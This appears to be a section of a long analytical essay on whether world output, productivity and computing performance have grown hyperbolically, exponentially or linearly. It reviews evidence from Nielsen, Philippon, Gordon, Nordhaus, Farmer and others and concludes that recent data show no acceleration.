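None of the three dates is very secure. Nielsen's paper appeared in a small journal, the *Journal of Economic Library*, and he identifies the break by looking for the point where the data leave a straight line. He plots 1 divided by output, which turns a hyperbola with B = 1 into a straight line falling to zero. This makes the old data easy to check but squeezes the modern data into the bottom of the graph. On his fitted line, the value for 1955 is less than 2% of the value for the year 1000. The gap between the 2008 value and zero, which corresponds to infinite output, is only about 0.25% of the value for the year 1000.

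The plot therefore makes it easy to underestimate how far the economy has moved from the curve, even though Nielsen magnifies the last part separately. In his 2017 paper on the Anthropocene, he describes population and output as still close to their historical hyperbolas. But by then his curve for output had passed its singularity, which he had moved from 1972 to 1979 after refitting Maddison's data.

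Korotayev is a much more widely published researcher on long-run growth, but his chapter appears in a series he has co-edited, and he supports the 1973 date mainly with his own group's earlier papers. He reports that von Foerster's equation explains 99.6% of the variation in world population between 1000 and 1970. That close fit is little evidence about the years after 1970, when the equation stopped working.

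Roodman's test has a better statistical basis than any of these, because it specifies how large the deviations should be. It gives a run of low values from 1990 but no break date. The growth rates themselves are the simplest guide, and they do not depend on a choice of curve. Population growth stopped rising in the 1960s, and output growth was highest between 1950 and 1973. For output, 1973 is therefore a more useful date than 1955, although the 1973 oil crisis makes the change look more sudden than any change in technology probably was.

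Population may also join a new hyperbola after leaving an old one. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds two earlier interruptions, from 500 BCE to 500 CE and from 1200 to 1400. Population later settled on a much slower hyperbola after the first and a slightly faster one after the second. Birchenall points out that someone who extended the Neolithic trend from 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The evidence for the first interruption comes from the same poor ancient data as the curves, so it is at best a reason for caution about treating the present slowdown as final.

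### The Great Acceleration

Many environmental scientists describe the period after 1950 in nearly the opposite way. *The Trajectory of the Anthropocene* (2015), by the climate scientist Will Steffen and his colleagues, plots 24 indicators from 1750 to 2010. Half track human activity, such as population, output, energy use, fertiliser consumption and international tourism, and the rest track the state of the planet, such as carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and the loss of tropical forest. Most of the curves steepen around 1950, a change the group calls the Great Acceleration.

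Steffen's group and the researchers who see a slowdown mostly measure different things. Steffen's graphs have ordinary axes, so the steepness of a line shows how much is added each year. World output grew by about $70 billion a year between 1913 and 1950 and by $1,900 billion a year between 2000 and 2019. These absolute amounts matter for the climate or a rainforest, because burning twice as much coal releases twice as much carbon dioxide, whatever the percentage growth rate.

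However, steady exponential growth also looks steep at the right-hand side of a chart with ordinary axes, so the steepness does not show that growth has become explosive. If something grows by 2% every year from 1750 to 2010, about 70% of the total increase comes after 1950.

The growth rate of output did rise, from 1.8% a year between 1913 and 1950 to 4.9% between 1950 and 1973, which would be a clear bend even on a logarithmic plot. Some of this was recovery, since the earlier period included two world wars and the Great Depression, and the boom began in countries that were still rebuilding. But the new rate was also more than double the 2.1% of 1870 to 1913.

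The Great Acceleration was a real step up in growth, and yearly additions have kept increasing since. But the growth rate stopped rising by the early 1970s. Since then, world output has grown at 3% to 4% a year over long periods, which is close to exponential. Nielsen also describes the current growth of the world economy as roughly exponential.

World population kept rising by large numbers after its growth rate began to fall. According to the census figures in Nielsen's 2017 paper, the third billion took 29 years to add, the fourth 15, the fifth 13, the sixth 12 and the seventh 13. At a constant growth rate of 2%, the fourth billion would also have taken about 14 years, but the seventh would have taken less than eight.

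Nielsen objects to the idea of a Great Acceleration for another reason. He argues that hyperbolic growth alone explains why human impact seems to have arrived so suddenly, without any special event around 1950. His curve for output does give a growth rate of 4.5% in 1950, close to the rate during the boom. But it also implies that the growth rate would keep rising, which did not happen. A one-time rise in the growth rate fits the whole period since 1950 better than the end of his hyperbola does.

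### Catch-up growth and the frontier

Much of the post-war boom was catch-up growth. Between 1950 and 1973, on Maddison's figures, output per person rose by about 8% a year in Japan and 4% in western Europe, but by only about 2.5% in the United States. As Japan and western Europe closed the gap, their growth slowed.

China then became the largest case of catch-up growth. It produced roughly 12% of world output in 2000, on Maddison's estimates, and officially grew by about 9% a year until 2019. If both figures are right, the rest of the world grew by about 2.5% a year, compared with 3.7% for the world as a whole. Critics have long suspected that the official Chinese figures are too high, which would make the gap between those two rates smaller. Even so, China's catch-up growth accounts for much of the difference between world growth after 2000 and in the previous quarter-century.

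Nielsen's regional curves show how a world total can hide changes in its parts. Western Europe left its hyperbola between 1900 and 1910, eastern Europe around 1890, and the countries of the former Soviet Union around 1870. Asia stayed on its hyperbola until about 1950 and then temporarily grew faster. The world curve shows no break until 1955. These dates also depend on Nielsen's choice of B = 1. The curve for western Europe reaches infinity in 1929, so the region could leave it without its growth falling. If the hyperbola reflected progress in the most advanced economies, it is odd that it failed in western Europe half a century before it did for the world.

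Catch-up can make total world output look explosive and then slow suddenly, even if frontier technology grows at a constant rate throughout. Suppose a rich region's output grows by 2% a year. A poorer region has four times as many people, produces a tenth as much per person, and grows by 7% a year by copying the rich region's methods. At first, their combined output grows by about 3.4% a year. As the poorer region's share of the total increases, combined growth rises to about 4.8% after 24 years and about 6% after 48. By then the poorer region has caught up and has nothing left to copy, so combined growth drops to 2%.

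## Has productivity in the richest economies grown exponentially?

The best evidence for exponential growth is output per person in the richest economies. In the United States it has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, enough to multiply income about twentyfold in 150 years, and Davidson sees no sign that growth is speeding up. In the worked example that began with 2% growth in 1900, a B of 0.3 raised growth to 5% by 2000. American growth never settled anywhere near 5%, so B for output per person must be well below 0.3.

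Other rich countries fit a steady exponential less well. The table shows yearly growth in output per person, using Angus Maddison's estimates.

| Period | United States | Britain | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| 1973–1998 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Britain grew by about 1% a year for eighty years and then by about 2% a year for the next fifty, which looks more like a one-time increase in the growth rate than a constant rate. Western Europe grew about five times as fast between 1950 and 1973 as it had between 1913 and 1950. War damage and catch-up account for much of that difference.

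Using the United States as the frontier avoids these complications, but it also makes growth since 1870 look steadier, because it selects the country that later moved ahead. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014), in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, find that Australia and Britain had the highest productivity at the start of their series, and that the United States took the lead in the early twentieth century. If the frontier is whichever country was richest at the time, its output per person grew by about 1% a year between 1870 and 1913, and by about 2% afterwards.

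### How economists calculate TFP

To separate technology from the other sources of growth, economists usually assume that output follows this equation:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of hours worked, and A is TFP. The weight α determines how much capital contributes. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat set it at 0.3 for all countries and years. In terms of growth rates, the equation becomes:

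TFP growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × growth in hours

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours by 1%. Capital contributes 1.2 percentage points and hours contribute 0.7, which leaves 1.1% for TFP. If workers also become better educated, and this is equivalent to 0.5% more labour, TFP growth falls by 0.35 points to 0.75%. Raising capital's weight from 0.3 to 0.4 in the original example would reduce TFP growth from 1.1% to 0.8%.

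Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2018) acknowledge in *Long-Term Growth and Productivity Trends* that the split between capital and TFP is fragile, because they have to assume that capital's weight never changes, guess how long machines last, and rely on price indices that miss some of the improvement in computers. If statisticians underestimate how much better a company's new computers are, they record too little growth in its capital and attribute the difference to TFP.

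TFP growth also understates the full effect of technology, because better methods make it worthwhile to invest in more machines. In the standard model, output per hour eventually grows about 1.4 times as fast as TFP, so TFP growth of 1.4% a year leads to growth in output per hour of about 2% a year.

### The wave in the middle of the century

For their 2014 paper, Bergeaud and colleagues assembled figures on output, employment, working time and investment for 13 advanced countries from 1890. They estimated each country's capital by adding up past investment and subtracting depreciation, using the same depreciation rates for every country. Many of the older figures are uncertain, but the researchers consider the large differences between periods and countries reliable.

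They find two waves of productivity growth. The larger came from electricity, the internal combustion engine and industrial chemistry. In the United States it accelerated in the 1920s and 1930s and weakened over the next two decades. It reached most other countries after the Second World War. The second wave, from computers and communications, was smaller and shorter.

The economist Robert Gordon called the first of these "one big wave" and describes its rise and decline at length in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). His estimates for the United States show a much clearer peak in productivity than in output per person.

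| Period | Output per person | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.5% (from 1890) |
| 1920–1970 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Growth in output per person stayed closer to 2% partly because changes in working time offset changes in productivity growth. Hours worked per American fell between 1920 and 1970 as the working week became shorter, then rose slightly as more women took paid jobs. More capital and better education also supported growth when TFP was rising slowly. The steady 2% growth is therefore weak evidence that technology advanced at a constant rate.

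The estimated size of the wave depends on the method. For 1890 to 1913, Bergeaud and colleagues attribute 1.0 percentage point of yearly American growth to TFP, about twice Gordon's rate for a similar period. Gordon's figure is lower partly because he subtracts the contribution of education. Both find that productivity's contribution to American growth has declined since 1950, except between 1995 and 2005. That later wave barely reached Britain and never reached the euro area or Japan.

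Gordon thinks growth slowed because recent inventions changed production and daily life less than electricity and the car did. More optimistic economists, including Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, expect digital technology to produce a large wave of productivity growth once companies have learned to use it. They can cite electricity, which took 50 to 60 years to go from a working dynamo to full use in factories.

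Some evidence also suggests that the slowdown did not begin with the technology itself. Bergeaud and colleagues cite research which found that the most productive companies in rich countries had not slowed down in the 2000s. A study of French companies found the same. A national average can fall if weak companies survive for longer, or if workers and capital stop moving to the best ones. This makes TFP a less direct measure of invention, though the evidence from individual companies doesn't show that frontier technology was accelerating.

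### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) argues that economists see a slowdown because they expect exponential growth. It proposes that TFP rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. In the terms used earlier, B is −1 rather than 0.

On a scale where American TFP was 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. At first that was growth of 2.45% a year. After about 40 years TFP had doubled, so the same yearly gain was about 1.2%, and by 2019 it was about 0.9%. In this account there was no slowdown in the 1970s, because the growth rate was falling the whole time.

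Philippon tested this by imagining two forecasters in 1983. Both know American TFP since 1947, but one fits a straight line and the other an exponential. Both fit the data up to 1983 about equally well. But from 1984 to 2019, actual TFP stayed close to the straight line and fell further and further below the exponential. With Philippon's yearly gain of 0.0245, TFP would reach 2.8 in 2019, while an exponential through the 1947 and 1983 values would reach 3.5.

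The result could depend on the starting date, so he also repeated the test year by year. He fitted each model to past data, giving recent years more weight, and used it to predict TFP ten years ahead. The data came from an extended version of the database by Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, which covers 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. The straight line gave better forecasts for every country, and the exponential model's average error was 30% to 60% larger. The straight line's advantage was smaller for the United States alone. Even in Taiwan, where TFP grew about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, the gains were closer to constant amounts than constant percentages.

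A single straight line doesn't fit the whole American series. Philippon finds one break, most likely in 1933, but plausibly any time from the late 1920s to the start of the Second World War. With TFP set to 1 in 1890, the yearly gain was 0.017 before the break and 0.057 after it. The second figure looks too low, because he also reports TFP rising from about 1.75 in 1933 to about 8 in 2019, which requires an average gain of about 0.073 a year. With either figure, the yearly gain more than tripled.

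This break could explain why output per person seems to grow exponentially at a steady rate even though TFP growth keeps falling. TFP growth falls from 1.7% in 1890 to 1.0% in the early 1930s, jumps above 3%, then declines to about 0.9% by 2019. Averaged over more than a century, these rates could look constant.

Living standards would still rise by larger and larger amounts, because companies keep adding capital as technology improves. But the percentage growth rate would tend towards zero. Philippon forecasts American output in 2060 under both models, assuming the population stays the same. With exponential TFP growth, output would be double its 2020 level (range 1.6 to 2.6 times). With constant gains, it would be 1.59 times that level (range 1.42 to 1.76).

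### Objections to the linear model

The breaks are the hardest part of Philippon's theory to defend. He finds two more in British data, around 1650 and 1830, and links the later ones to technologies used throughout the economy, such as electric power. *Is growth linear, not exponential?* (2022) accepts his evidence for the twentieth century but objects that he doesn't explain how often breaks should occur or how large they should be. Philippon suggests a 0.5% to 1% chance of a break each year. If growth accelerated over the very long run, breaks would have to become more frequent, which random breaks at a constant rate would not do.

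Growth accelerated from one break to the next. TFP grew by about 0.35% a year just after the 1650 break, 0.8% after the 1830 break and 3.3% after the 1930s break. The growth rate falls within each era but starts higher in the next. The gaps between breaks also shortened, from 180 years to about 100. If the next gap had shrunk by the same proportion, a break would have come in the 1980s, as computers spread, but Philippon finds none. Two gaps are far too few to establish a pattern, but linear growth within each era is compatible with explosive growth across eras.

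Breaks also make it easier to fit a curve to the past. A straight line with one break has four adjustable parameters, compared with two for an exponential. In a comment below *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, one reader describes simulating 133 years of exponential TFP growth with realistic random variation, and finding that a two-part straight line consistently fitted the data better than an exponential. This is a serious problem for the historical argument, but less so for the forecasting tests, because Philippon scored both models on years that were not used to fit them.

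The comparison across the 23 countries is also weaker evidence about frontier growth than the American results, because many of those countries were catching up with the United States after the war. Catch-up growth slows as the gap closes, so a straight line would forecast their TFP better than an exponential even if technology at the frontier grew exponentially.

*Report likelihood ratios* (2022) challenges those results too. It first finds that the American data since 1954 are about 50 times more probable under a linear model than under an exponential one. But the percentage swings in TFP from year to year became smaller over this period. Philippon's model predicts this automatically, because random shocks of a constant size matter less as TFP grows. When both models allow the size of the shocks to change over time, the ratio drops from about 50 to 1.56. Someone who considered the two models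 equally likely at the start would then give the linear model a probability of only 61%.

The same post compares the linear and exponential models on a much longer run of British data, with breaks in each model around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The data favor the exponential model by a factor of more than 3,700. The post treats that number as too large to trust, since a mistake in the calculation is more likely than evidence that strong. Still, the British data don't support the linear model.

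Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) have since tested the two models more carefully in *Is Growth Additive?*. They allow the trend in both models to change gradually and judge each model by the probability it gave to actual TFP ten years later. They begin with 90% of the weight on exponential growth. The data up to 1960 barely change this, partly because growth was slow before the First World War and partly because of the break around 1930. The economist Robert Solow, who introduced the modern calculation of TFP in 1957, had data only from 1909 to 1949, so he could not have distinguished the two models. From the 1970s, the weight moves towards constant gains, and by 2022 nearly all of it is on that model.

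This result holds when both models allow four levels of volatility, which weakens the objection that the linear model does better only because shocks have shrunk. The linear model's average squared error is also less than half the exponential model's when the test compares only the central forecasts. Jones and colleagues report that professional forecasters' predictions since 1992 fit the linear model better too. This is weaker evidence, because forecasters who simply expected recent slow growth to continue would have made similar predictions.

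Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out every curve between a straight line and an exponential. A growth rate that fell more slowly than Philippon's model requires could also fit the data. An abstract of the paper's 2026 working version uses the more cautious phrase "conditionally additive" for American TFP growth. There is strong evidence that American TFP has grown more slowly than a constant exponential since the war, but weaker evidence that it follows a straight line. Neither side finds acceleration.

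### Could mismeasurement hide an acceleration?

Official statistics probably miss part of the improvement in people's lives. GDP counts goods and services largely at their market prices, and search engines, online maps and video calls are often free. Statisticians also have to estimate the value of improvements in quality, such as a much better camera in a phone that costs the same as last year's model. When they underestimate that value, they overstate inflation and understate growth.

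However, measurement error can hide acceleration only if the error grows over time. If statisticians missed one percentage point of growth in both 1955 and 2015, true growth would be higher in both years, but the trend would be the same.

The required increase in measurement error is large. In the American figures Philippon uses, which subtract the effect of education, TFP growth fell from about 2% a year in the early 1950s to 0.5% after 2010. If the true rate stayed at 2%, statisticians must now be missing 1.5 percentage points more growth each year than in the 1950s. Within ten years the missing output would equal about 16% of measured output. For an economy the size of the United States in 2020, that is $3.4 trillion a year, or about $10,000 per person. This error would only be enough to make the true growth rate constant. If true TFP growth had instead doubled to 4%, the extra error would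 be 3.5 points a year, and after ten years the missing output would equal about 41% of measured output.

GDP misses much of the value of free digital services, which may well be worth thousands of dollars a year to some users. It also missed much of the value of electric light, running water and antibiotics, which were worth far more to people than they cost. Gordon argues that the unmeasured gains were larger in the middle of the twentieth century than they are today. If so, counting them would make the slowdown look worse.

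Several research teams have looked for an increase in measurement error. According to Bergeaud and colleagues, these teams agree that the error has stayed fairly stable for decades and therefore can't explain the recent slowdown. The slowdown also extends well beyond the industries that use digital technology most. Mismeasurement could still account for some of the apparent slowdown, but the error would have to be much larger than these studies suggest to hide explosive growth.

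### How soon an effect from AI would appear

AI could raise measured productivity by moving work from people to machines that improve faster. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that earlier automation did much the same. In its preliminary estimates for important American industries, capital's productivity at individual tasks grew at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's. Total factor productivity rose mainly because machines kept improving and took over more tasks.

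Figures for 2025 and 2026 alone cannot show whether AI has started a similar change across the economy. The commenter who ran the simulation puts average American TFP growth since 1955 at 0.7% a year, with typical swings of 1.1 percentage points from year to year. If AI permanently raised the growth rate by one percentage point, the increase would take about five years to show clearly in the average despite this noise, and an increase of half a point would take almost twenty.

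Revisions and recessions could make the wait longer. Philippon estimates that someone applying his methods to British data as they came in would not have recognised the break of 1830 until about 1850. A surge can also fade after it becomes visible. American productivity growth rose sharply after 1995 and looked like a lasting change for several years, but it slowed again in the mid-2000s, before the financial crisis.

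## Do inventions and the performance of machines show acceleration?

Computing began improving much faster around 1945, but its rate of improvement has been falling since the 1990s. Most other technologies with good data have improved far more slowly and at roughly steady rates, and a few have barely improved. Lists of important inventions often show acceleration, but they depend too much on what their compilers chose to include, so they can't settle the question.

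### Two centuries of computing

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He set the speed of a person calculating by hand at 1, which is about the speed of someone who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

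No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several together. He rated the oldest devices by the time they needed for an addition, the first computers by formulas that also include memory, and recent ones by standard software benchmarks. Because errors could build up across the linked tests, a colleague checked the result by having an ordinary Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was about 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion that Nordhaus had calculated.

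Before the Second World War, calculating machines improved slowly. In 1909 the Burroughs company claimed that a clerk could add a column of figures six times as fast with its machine as by hand. In 1946 a Japanese abacus champion could still beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan, in a contest held in Tokyo. The estimated break in the trend in Nordhaus's data is 1944, although neighbouring years fit about as well.

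*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the record to 2022, using the prices of chips rather than whole computers. The table shows how fast computing power per dollar grew, after inflation. The rows for calculators and computers come from Nordhaus. The rest come from Coyle and Hampton, with their figures converted to the same kind of growth rate.

| Period | Machines | Growth per year | Doubling time |
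|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Calculators | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 61% | 1.1 years |
| 2000–2005 | Central processors | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2015 | Central processors | 21% | 3.3 years |
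| 2015–2022 | Central processors | 3% | 21 years |
| 2006–2015 | Graphics processors | 33% | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | Graphics processors | 19% | 3.7 years |

The growth rate jumped in 1945, drifted down for the next three decades, jumped again in the mid-1980s, and has fallen since. The two jumps are the clearest changes in Nordhaus's data. The slowdowns after 2005 and 2015 are also statistically significant on most of Coyle and Hampton's benchmarks.

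The figure of 3% for recent central processors is probably too low. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them the cost of computing rose by 14% a year, perhaps because demand from AI and shortages during the pandemic pushed up prices. On the other three, the cost fell by an average of about 9% a year, which is still less than half the rate of the previous decade.

Part of the slowdown has a physical cause. Until about 2004, smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, so engineers could pack more of them onto a chip and run them faster without overheating it. When this stopped, the speed of individual processors stalled. Chip-makers started putting several processors on each chip instead, which speeds up only work that a program can divide among them.

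Moore's law is a poor guide to how computer performance has grown because it describes only the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that this number would double every year, and in 1975 he revised the prediction to every two years. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, a doubling about every two years. But Nordhaus estimates that between 1982 and 2001 performance grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law implied. Since 2000 it has grown more slowly than the law implied. Growth in the number of transistors can therefore look exponential even as performance growth speeds up and then slows down.

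### Hyperbola or break?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether progress in computing and communications is exponential. They used six data series that two other researchers had assembled on storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, including the cost of each. Five of the six begin in the nineteenth century. Each series contains only record-breaking devices, so it tracks the best technology of its time.

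They fitted a curve equivalent to dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) and estimated B for each series. They also allowed errors in nearby years to be correlated, so that a few good years in a row would not count as acceleration. B was above 0 in all six series, and the difference was statistically significant. When B is above 0, the doubling time falls by 0.69·B years every year until it reaches zero at the singularity. The estimated dates of these singularities were too uncertain to mean anything.

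However, two exponentials joined at a break fit about as well as a hyperbola. After a penalty for the extra parameters, they scored slightly better on five of the six series, but the differences were too small to favor either model. The long record of world output also leaves unclear whether the industrial revolution was a break between two exponentials or part of a single hyperbola.

Nagy and colleagues were wary of the model with two exponentials and a break between them, because a trend that changes once can change again, and the model doesn't predict when. That is a good point, but the hyperbola's predictions have been worse since. Their data come from a collection published in 2006, before most of the recent slowdown. Two exponentials would have predicted steady growth after that, and a hyperbola faster and faster growth, but the growth rate for processors fell by more than half.

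Other claims of very long acceleration depend on the choice of units. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) finds a trend faster than exponential in 800 years of small arms, from bows to modern rifles. The trend appears in a combined measure of performance, but not in the energy of the arrow or bullet. The paper derives the formula for this measure from the same historical data it uses to show the trend. With enough freedom to choose the formula, a smooth curve is much less surprising.

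### The costs of other technologies

Exponential improvement is common in technology, but its rate varies enormously. Popular books often extend the pattern in computing to technology as a whole. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, cites *The Second Machine Age*, which describes technical progress in general as exponential.

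Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies. Three energy sources show how widely the cost trends vary. Coal costs about as much as it did in 1890, after inflation. Nuclear electricity became two to three times more expensive after the first commercial plant opened in 1956. The cost of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013, in 2013 prices.

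Solar power has become far cheaper, but its progress did not accelerate. Its cost has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. The total decline since 1956 implies that it fell faster between 1956 and 1980, by about 18% a year.

Farmer and Lafond model each technology as an exponential trend with random shocks:

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + μ + a shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Unlike in an ordinary trend line, shocks in this model last. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive, next year's forecast starts from the higher price and does not assume a return to the old line. Errors therefore accumulate, and forecasts become less certain the further ahead they go.

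To test this, they forecast each cost from earlier dates, using only the data available then, and compared the forecasts with what happened. The errors were roughly the sizes the model predicted, once they allowed a shock in one year to carry over partly into the next. Some trends broke, but not often or severely enough to make the forecasts useless. For solar panels, they estimated only a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be as high as in 2013.

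This is good evidence that a steady exponential is a useful forecast over a couple of decades. It is much weaker evidence against gradual acceleration, because many of the series have only 15 or 20 data points. Suppose a technology's cost changes randomly by about 10 percentage points a year around its trend. If the average improvement rose from 8% a year in one decade to 12% in the next, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance by the usual statistical standard. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may hold only over periods of 50 years or less, since longer records appear to show computing improving faster than exponentially.

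It is also unclear whether time drives the improvement. Under Wright's law, the main alternative to Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production to date doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that the two laws predict costs almost equally well, because production has usually grown exponentially too. If production slowed, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but would fall more slowly under Wright's law.

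### How S-curves add up

A single technology usually follows an S-curve, but a series of S-curves can produce almost any shape, depending on when each begins and how far it goes.

Suppose each new kind of machine improves performance 100-fold before it levels off. If a new one takes over every 20 years, performance grows by an average of 23% a year, and growth is exponential over the long run. If each lasts only three quarters as long as the one before, the gaps are 20 years, 15 years, 11 years and so on. These gaps add up to 80 years, so performance follows a hyperbola with a singularity at that point. If each lasts longer than the one before, or improves performance less, growth slows.

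The 2009 blog post *Transcending Moore's Law* describes the history of computing as a chain of this kind. It argues that depressions and world wars did not meaningfully change the long-run trend. Nordhaus's results contradict this, because the largest change in his record comes in the middle of World War II, when engineers built the first electronic computers.

Counting new kinds of machine is a poor way to judge how fast performance is growing. Nordhaus lists six kinds since the age of manual calculation: mechanical calculators (1623), electromechanical calculators (1902), relays (1939), vacuum tubes (1942), transistors (1956) and microprocessors (1971). New kinds arrived much faster around the middle of the twentieth century, but none has replaced the microprocessor. Even so, performance improved fastest between 1985 and 1995, more than a decade after the microprocessor appeared.

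Graphics processors could be the start of a new curve. They were designed for video games, but they can do many calculations at once, which makes them well suited to AI. How much they have offset the slowdown depends on how fast users switched to them. Coyle and Hampton had no figures for this, so they tried several assumptions. From 2015 to 2022, computing power per dollar would have grown by about 4% a year if graphics processors reached 5% of use, and by about 19% if they reached half.

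### Why the economy did not follow

Nordhaus roughly estimates that in the middle of the twentieth century, American workers had on average about as much machine computation per hour of work as one person could do by hand. By 2005 they had about a trillion times as much. Output per person roughly tripled over the same period.

Nordhaus gives two reasons for the difference. As computing became cheaper, people used it for less and less valuable tasks, so a trillionfold increase in calculation brought far less than a trillionfold increase in value. Computers were also a small part of the economy. Together with software and office equipment, they made up 0.1% of America's capital in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000.

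The standard calculation of total factor productivity, in which capital has a weight of about 0.3, gives an estimate of the effect of that small share. If all computing equipment improved by 61% a year around 2000, it would add 0.61 × 0.023 × 0.3, or about 0.4 percentage points, to yearly growth. The same calculation for 1945 gives about 0.01 points, although computers were improving by 45% a year. The figure for 2000 is probably too high, since software and office equipment did not improve as fast as processors. But the difference between the two years helps explain why the economic effect of computers became visible only in the 1990s.

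Electricity had a much larger effect than computing, though the technology improved far more slowly. Its price fell by 6% a year relative to wages during its first half-century, compared with 47% a year for computing after the war. Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing power does not limit productivity today. They think companies more often lack the skills and organisation to use it well.

Knowledge about computing does not necessarily grow as fast as machines improve. *What Next?*, a paper on research goals for the field, puts the doubling time at 18 months for the technology and about five years for the research literature.

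### Counting major inventions

Lists of inventions cover technology more broadly than data on any one kind of machine. In 1948, the historian of science Samuel Lilley published a list of more than 200 inventions, dating from 5500 BCE to the 1940s. He gave each a score between 0.1 and 1 for its effect on industry, and added up the scores to estimate humanity's total stock of technology at any date. Paradiso (2023), in *A reconstruction of the time series of global technology*, revised the list and extended it to 2000.

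Paradiso lists 26 major inventions for the 1960s, 25 for the 1970s, 37 for the 1980s and 45 for the 1990s, and sees a significant acceleration. The total for the last two decades is about 60% higher than for the first two, which would be unlikely if inventions arrived at a constant rate. The rise from 37 to 45 could easily be chance, since a decade's count would typically vary by about six.

Even if the whole increase is real, it doesn't show explosive growth, because yearly additions to a stock also rise when the stock grows exponentially. An increase of 60% in twenty years is about 2.4% a year, which would fit a stock growing constantly at that rate.

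The scores also limit how much the list can measure. The highest possible score is only ten times the lowest, so the microprocessor can count for at most ten times as much as a minor improvement to a pump. Colossus, a British code-breaking computer that stayed secret for decades after the war, gets 0.9 out of 1, but another historian might reasonably have given it half that.

A list of inventions may include too many recent ones, because they are familiar and their exact dates are easy to look up, or too few, because an invention can take decades to prove important. Paradiso found that Lilley had missed several from the 1930s and early 1940s because their importance wasn't yet clear, and ended his own series in 2000 to avoid the same mistake. The apparent acceleration also occurs in the part of the series that Paradiso compiled himself, with the help of Wikipedia, so some of it may be due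 to the change of author.

Paradiso compares the series with world output per person and finds that the two changed pace at similar times over the long run. But at the end of the series, in the 1980s and 1990s, the inventions in it became more frequent while output per person grew more slowly than it had before 1973.

### A hyperbola with an R² of 0.99

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, claim to have found hyperbolic growth in 40,000 years of technology. They divide history into four eras: hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, industry, and the present era of science and automation. Each era has six phases. They then measure how often technology moves from one phase to the next, and fit the equation

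phase changes per year = C/(t₀ − t)

where C is a constant and t₀, the date of the singularity, is 2106. The fit has an R² of 0.99, which means that the curve accounts for 99% of the variation in the rate.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the dates come from the theory the curve is supposed to support. The theory holds that the six phases take up roughly the same proportions of every era, and Grinin and colleagues use those proportions to date the phases still to come. If eras also get shorter by a similar factor each time, the phases will fall close to a hyperbola almost automatically.

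A high R² is also easy to achieve with data like these. If each of twelve rates is twice the one before, the last two account for about 80% of the variation, so a curve that passes close to them will have a high R² even if it fits the rest badly. Fitting the logarithms of the rates gives the older points more influence, but the range is so large that R² stays high. If phases ranged from 10,000 years to 20 years in length, and a typical phase were 50% longer or shorter than the curve predicted, R² would still be about 0.95. Von Foerster's equation for world population also had a very high R² just before it failed.

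The data can show very little about the last century. The current era began in 1950, and its first three phases last until the 2060s or 2070s, so fewer than three have ended so far. A count of phases also doesn't measure how much technology improved in each. If every phase doubled humanity's technical ability, the curve would imply a different value of B than if every phase multiplied it by ten.

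Grinin and colleagues treat the 2106 singularity as an inflection point, where the long acceleration ends and a slowdown begins, rather than a moment of infinite progress. They expect technology to speed up after the 2030s and slow down late in the century, with global population ageing contributing to both. They attribute the apparent slowdown since the 1970s to temporary fluctuations. That may be right, but a theory that allows for long fluctuations in either direction is hard to test against a few decades of data.

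### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known claim that technology is accelerating. His "law of accelerating returns", as quoted by Nagy and colleagues, says that "the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially". This would be explosive growth without a singularity, with the growth rate g proportional to e^(θt), where θ is a positive constant.

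Nagy and colleagues tested this curve on their six series. It scored worse than the hyperbola on four of them, but the differences were too small to rule it out. The longer record of computing is stronger evidence against it. If the growth rate were itself growing exponentially, it would never fall for long, but it fell between 1945 and 1985 and again after 1995.

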